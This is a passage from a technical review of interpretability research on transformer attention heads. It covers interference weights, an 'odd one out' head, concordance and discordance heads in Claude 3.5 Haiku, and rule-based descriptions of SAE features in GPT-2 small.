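Another reason for caution is that a connection in the weights may have no useful effect on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates this in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of such connections with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only 0.01. Large connections can be useless or harmful because many features share a small space.

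Connections between features that never occur together could be of this kind. So many features with a common theme are unlikely to have come together by chance, but a direct test would be better. Researchers could add the sentiment key feature to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question and check whether the head attends to that answer.

If the head has one function, its OV dimension is probably large because it has to copy many kinds of content, but its QK dimension could still be small. If the key and query weights each map every mark of relevance to nearly the same direction, one match covers all the cases. If the directions are only loosely similar, the head may need further matches to tell the cases apart.

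Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to represent this head as a single high-rank feature. They leave open whether most attention features have ranks of about 2 to 6 or whether some need nearly the full head dimension.

### Attending to the odd one out

Another head in the same model attends from a word to one that does not belong with it. In texts that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

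They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all were in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Random attention would have done so in about 20%.

This works because the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, that similarity is +0.17. After subtracting the average across countries or cities, the team found that a country's query vector had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere.

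The softmax turns this suppression into attention to the foreign city. If the four local cities each score −4 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 93% of the attention that goes to the five cities.

A single query-key match could not produce this pattern. Each country's query and each city's key would be a single number, and the product of the two could not be negative for every country's own cities and zero for all other cities. Exact zeros would require as many dimensions as there are countries, although approximate zeros need fewer. The general rule "avoid members of the same set" therefore has a QK dimension well above 1.

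The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia to the position of the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, reduced it to 0.10.

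With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the suppression rule explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". Luger and colleagues consider the rule one part of what the head does with places. They do not describe what the head moves, so this case is evidence about the head's condition but not about coupling.

### Conditions that determine the content

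Kamath and colleagues give the strongest example of coupling. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads read similar features at "banana" and move information from there to the colour word, but which heads attend differs between the two questions.

"Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits and write a feature for a plausible property. "Discordance heads" attend to it when the colour does not fit and write a feature for a discordant statement. What the heads write therefore indicates whether the colour fits, and little of it depends on differences in what they read from "banana".

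To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a feature for "red" and weakened one for "yellow" on the query side of these heads. Attention from the concordance heads fell, attention from the discordance heads rose, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

Swapping the OV circuits of the two types of head would presumably make the model give wrong answers, so the condition and content belong together here. Their dimensions could still be very different. The QK circuits have to recognise many combinations of objects and properties, while the output may need only a direction or two. Kamath and colleagues did not measure either dimension, and they do not yet know how general these heads are.

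Source and content seem less tightly coupled when verbs such as "is" attend to "it" or "there", which Bushnaq and colleagues studied in a small model. The two conditions overlap, because the key piece for "there" also responds to "here" and "it", and only one of the associated value pieces is specific to either condition.

That piece, which is associated with "there", may only read something about the word itself, because the associations come from pieces that are important at the same token. The "it" match also often occurs when the verb and "it" are unrelated and in different sentences. The content is therefore tied more to the attended word than to its grammatical relation with the verb.

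### Describing features as rules

Researchers can also join condition and content by writing them as one rule. In GPT-2 small, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained an SAE on the output of each head and tried to predict when its features would be active. They used rules of the form

[k] … [q] → u,

where k is a feature at an earlier token, q is a feature at the present token, and u is the output feature. A rule applies if two numbers are positive:

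attention score = d_qᵀ W_QK d_k

value score = uᵀ W_V d_k.

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two input features, q and k, and u stands for both the output feature and the direction its encoder reads. The first number measures how strongly q attends to k, and the second measures how strongly k activates u once the head moves k.

Checking every pair of 24,576 input features would take too long, so Friedman and colleagues picked the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs.

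One first-layer feature can be described almost entirely by the rule "If … then". Another, active in texts about vehicles, requires a list of rules that pair words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with words such as "sober" and "cruise". About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers.

"Vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" all pair with "sober", so one match between vehicle words and driving words could replace several rules. These rules therefore do not show that a typical feature has a QK dimension of 100. The output feature is a single direction, so the rules describe many conditions for the same content.

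The good fit is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The test compared texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely exposes rules that are too broad, because few random texts come close to matching a rule.

Some features depend on more than two tokens. One such feature is active at "com" after an earlier "://", but is much less active if the text also contains "twitter". The attention score is 0.097 between "com" and "twitter" and 0.079 between "com" and "://", while the value score of "twitter" is close to zero. The word "twitter" therefore draws attention away from "://" without contributing to the feature.

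Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. They found possible distractors for more than a quarter of features in the first layer and for more in later layers. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A condition on two tokens therefore only approximates the behavior of many attention features.

The rules also assume that the same feature k attracts attention and supplies the content. This assumption works for "If … then" but fails for an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective, because the head chooses that token by its position but moves information about its meaning. A rule for this feature would need separate key and value features, and Friedman and colleagues leave such rules to future work.
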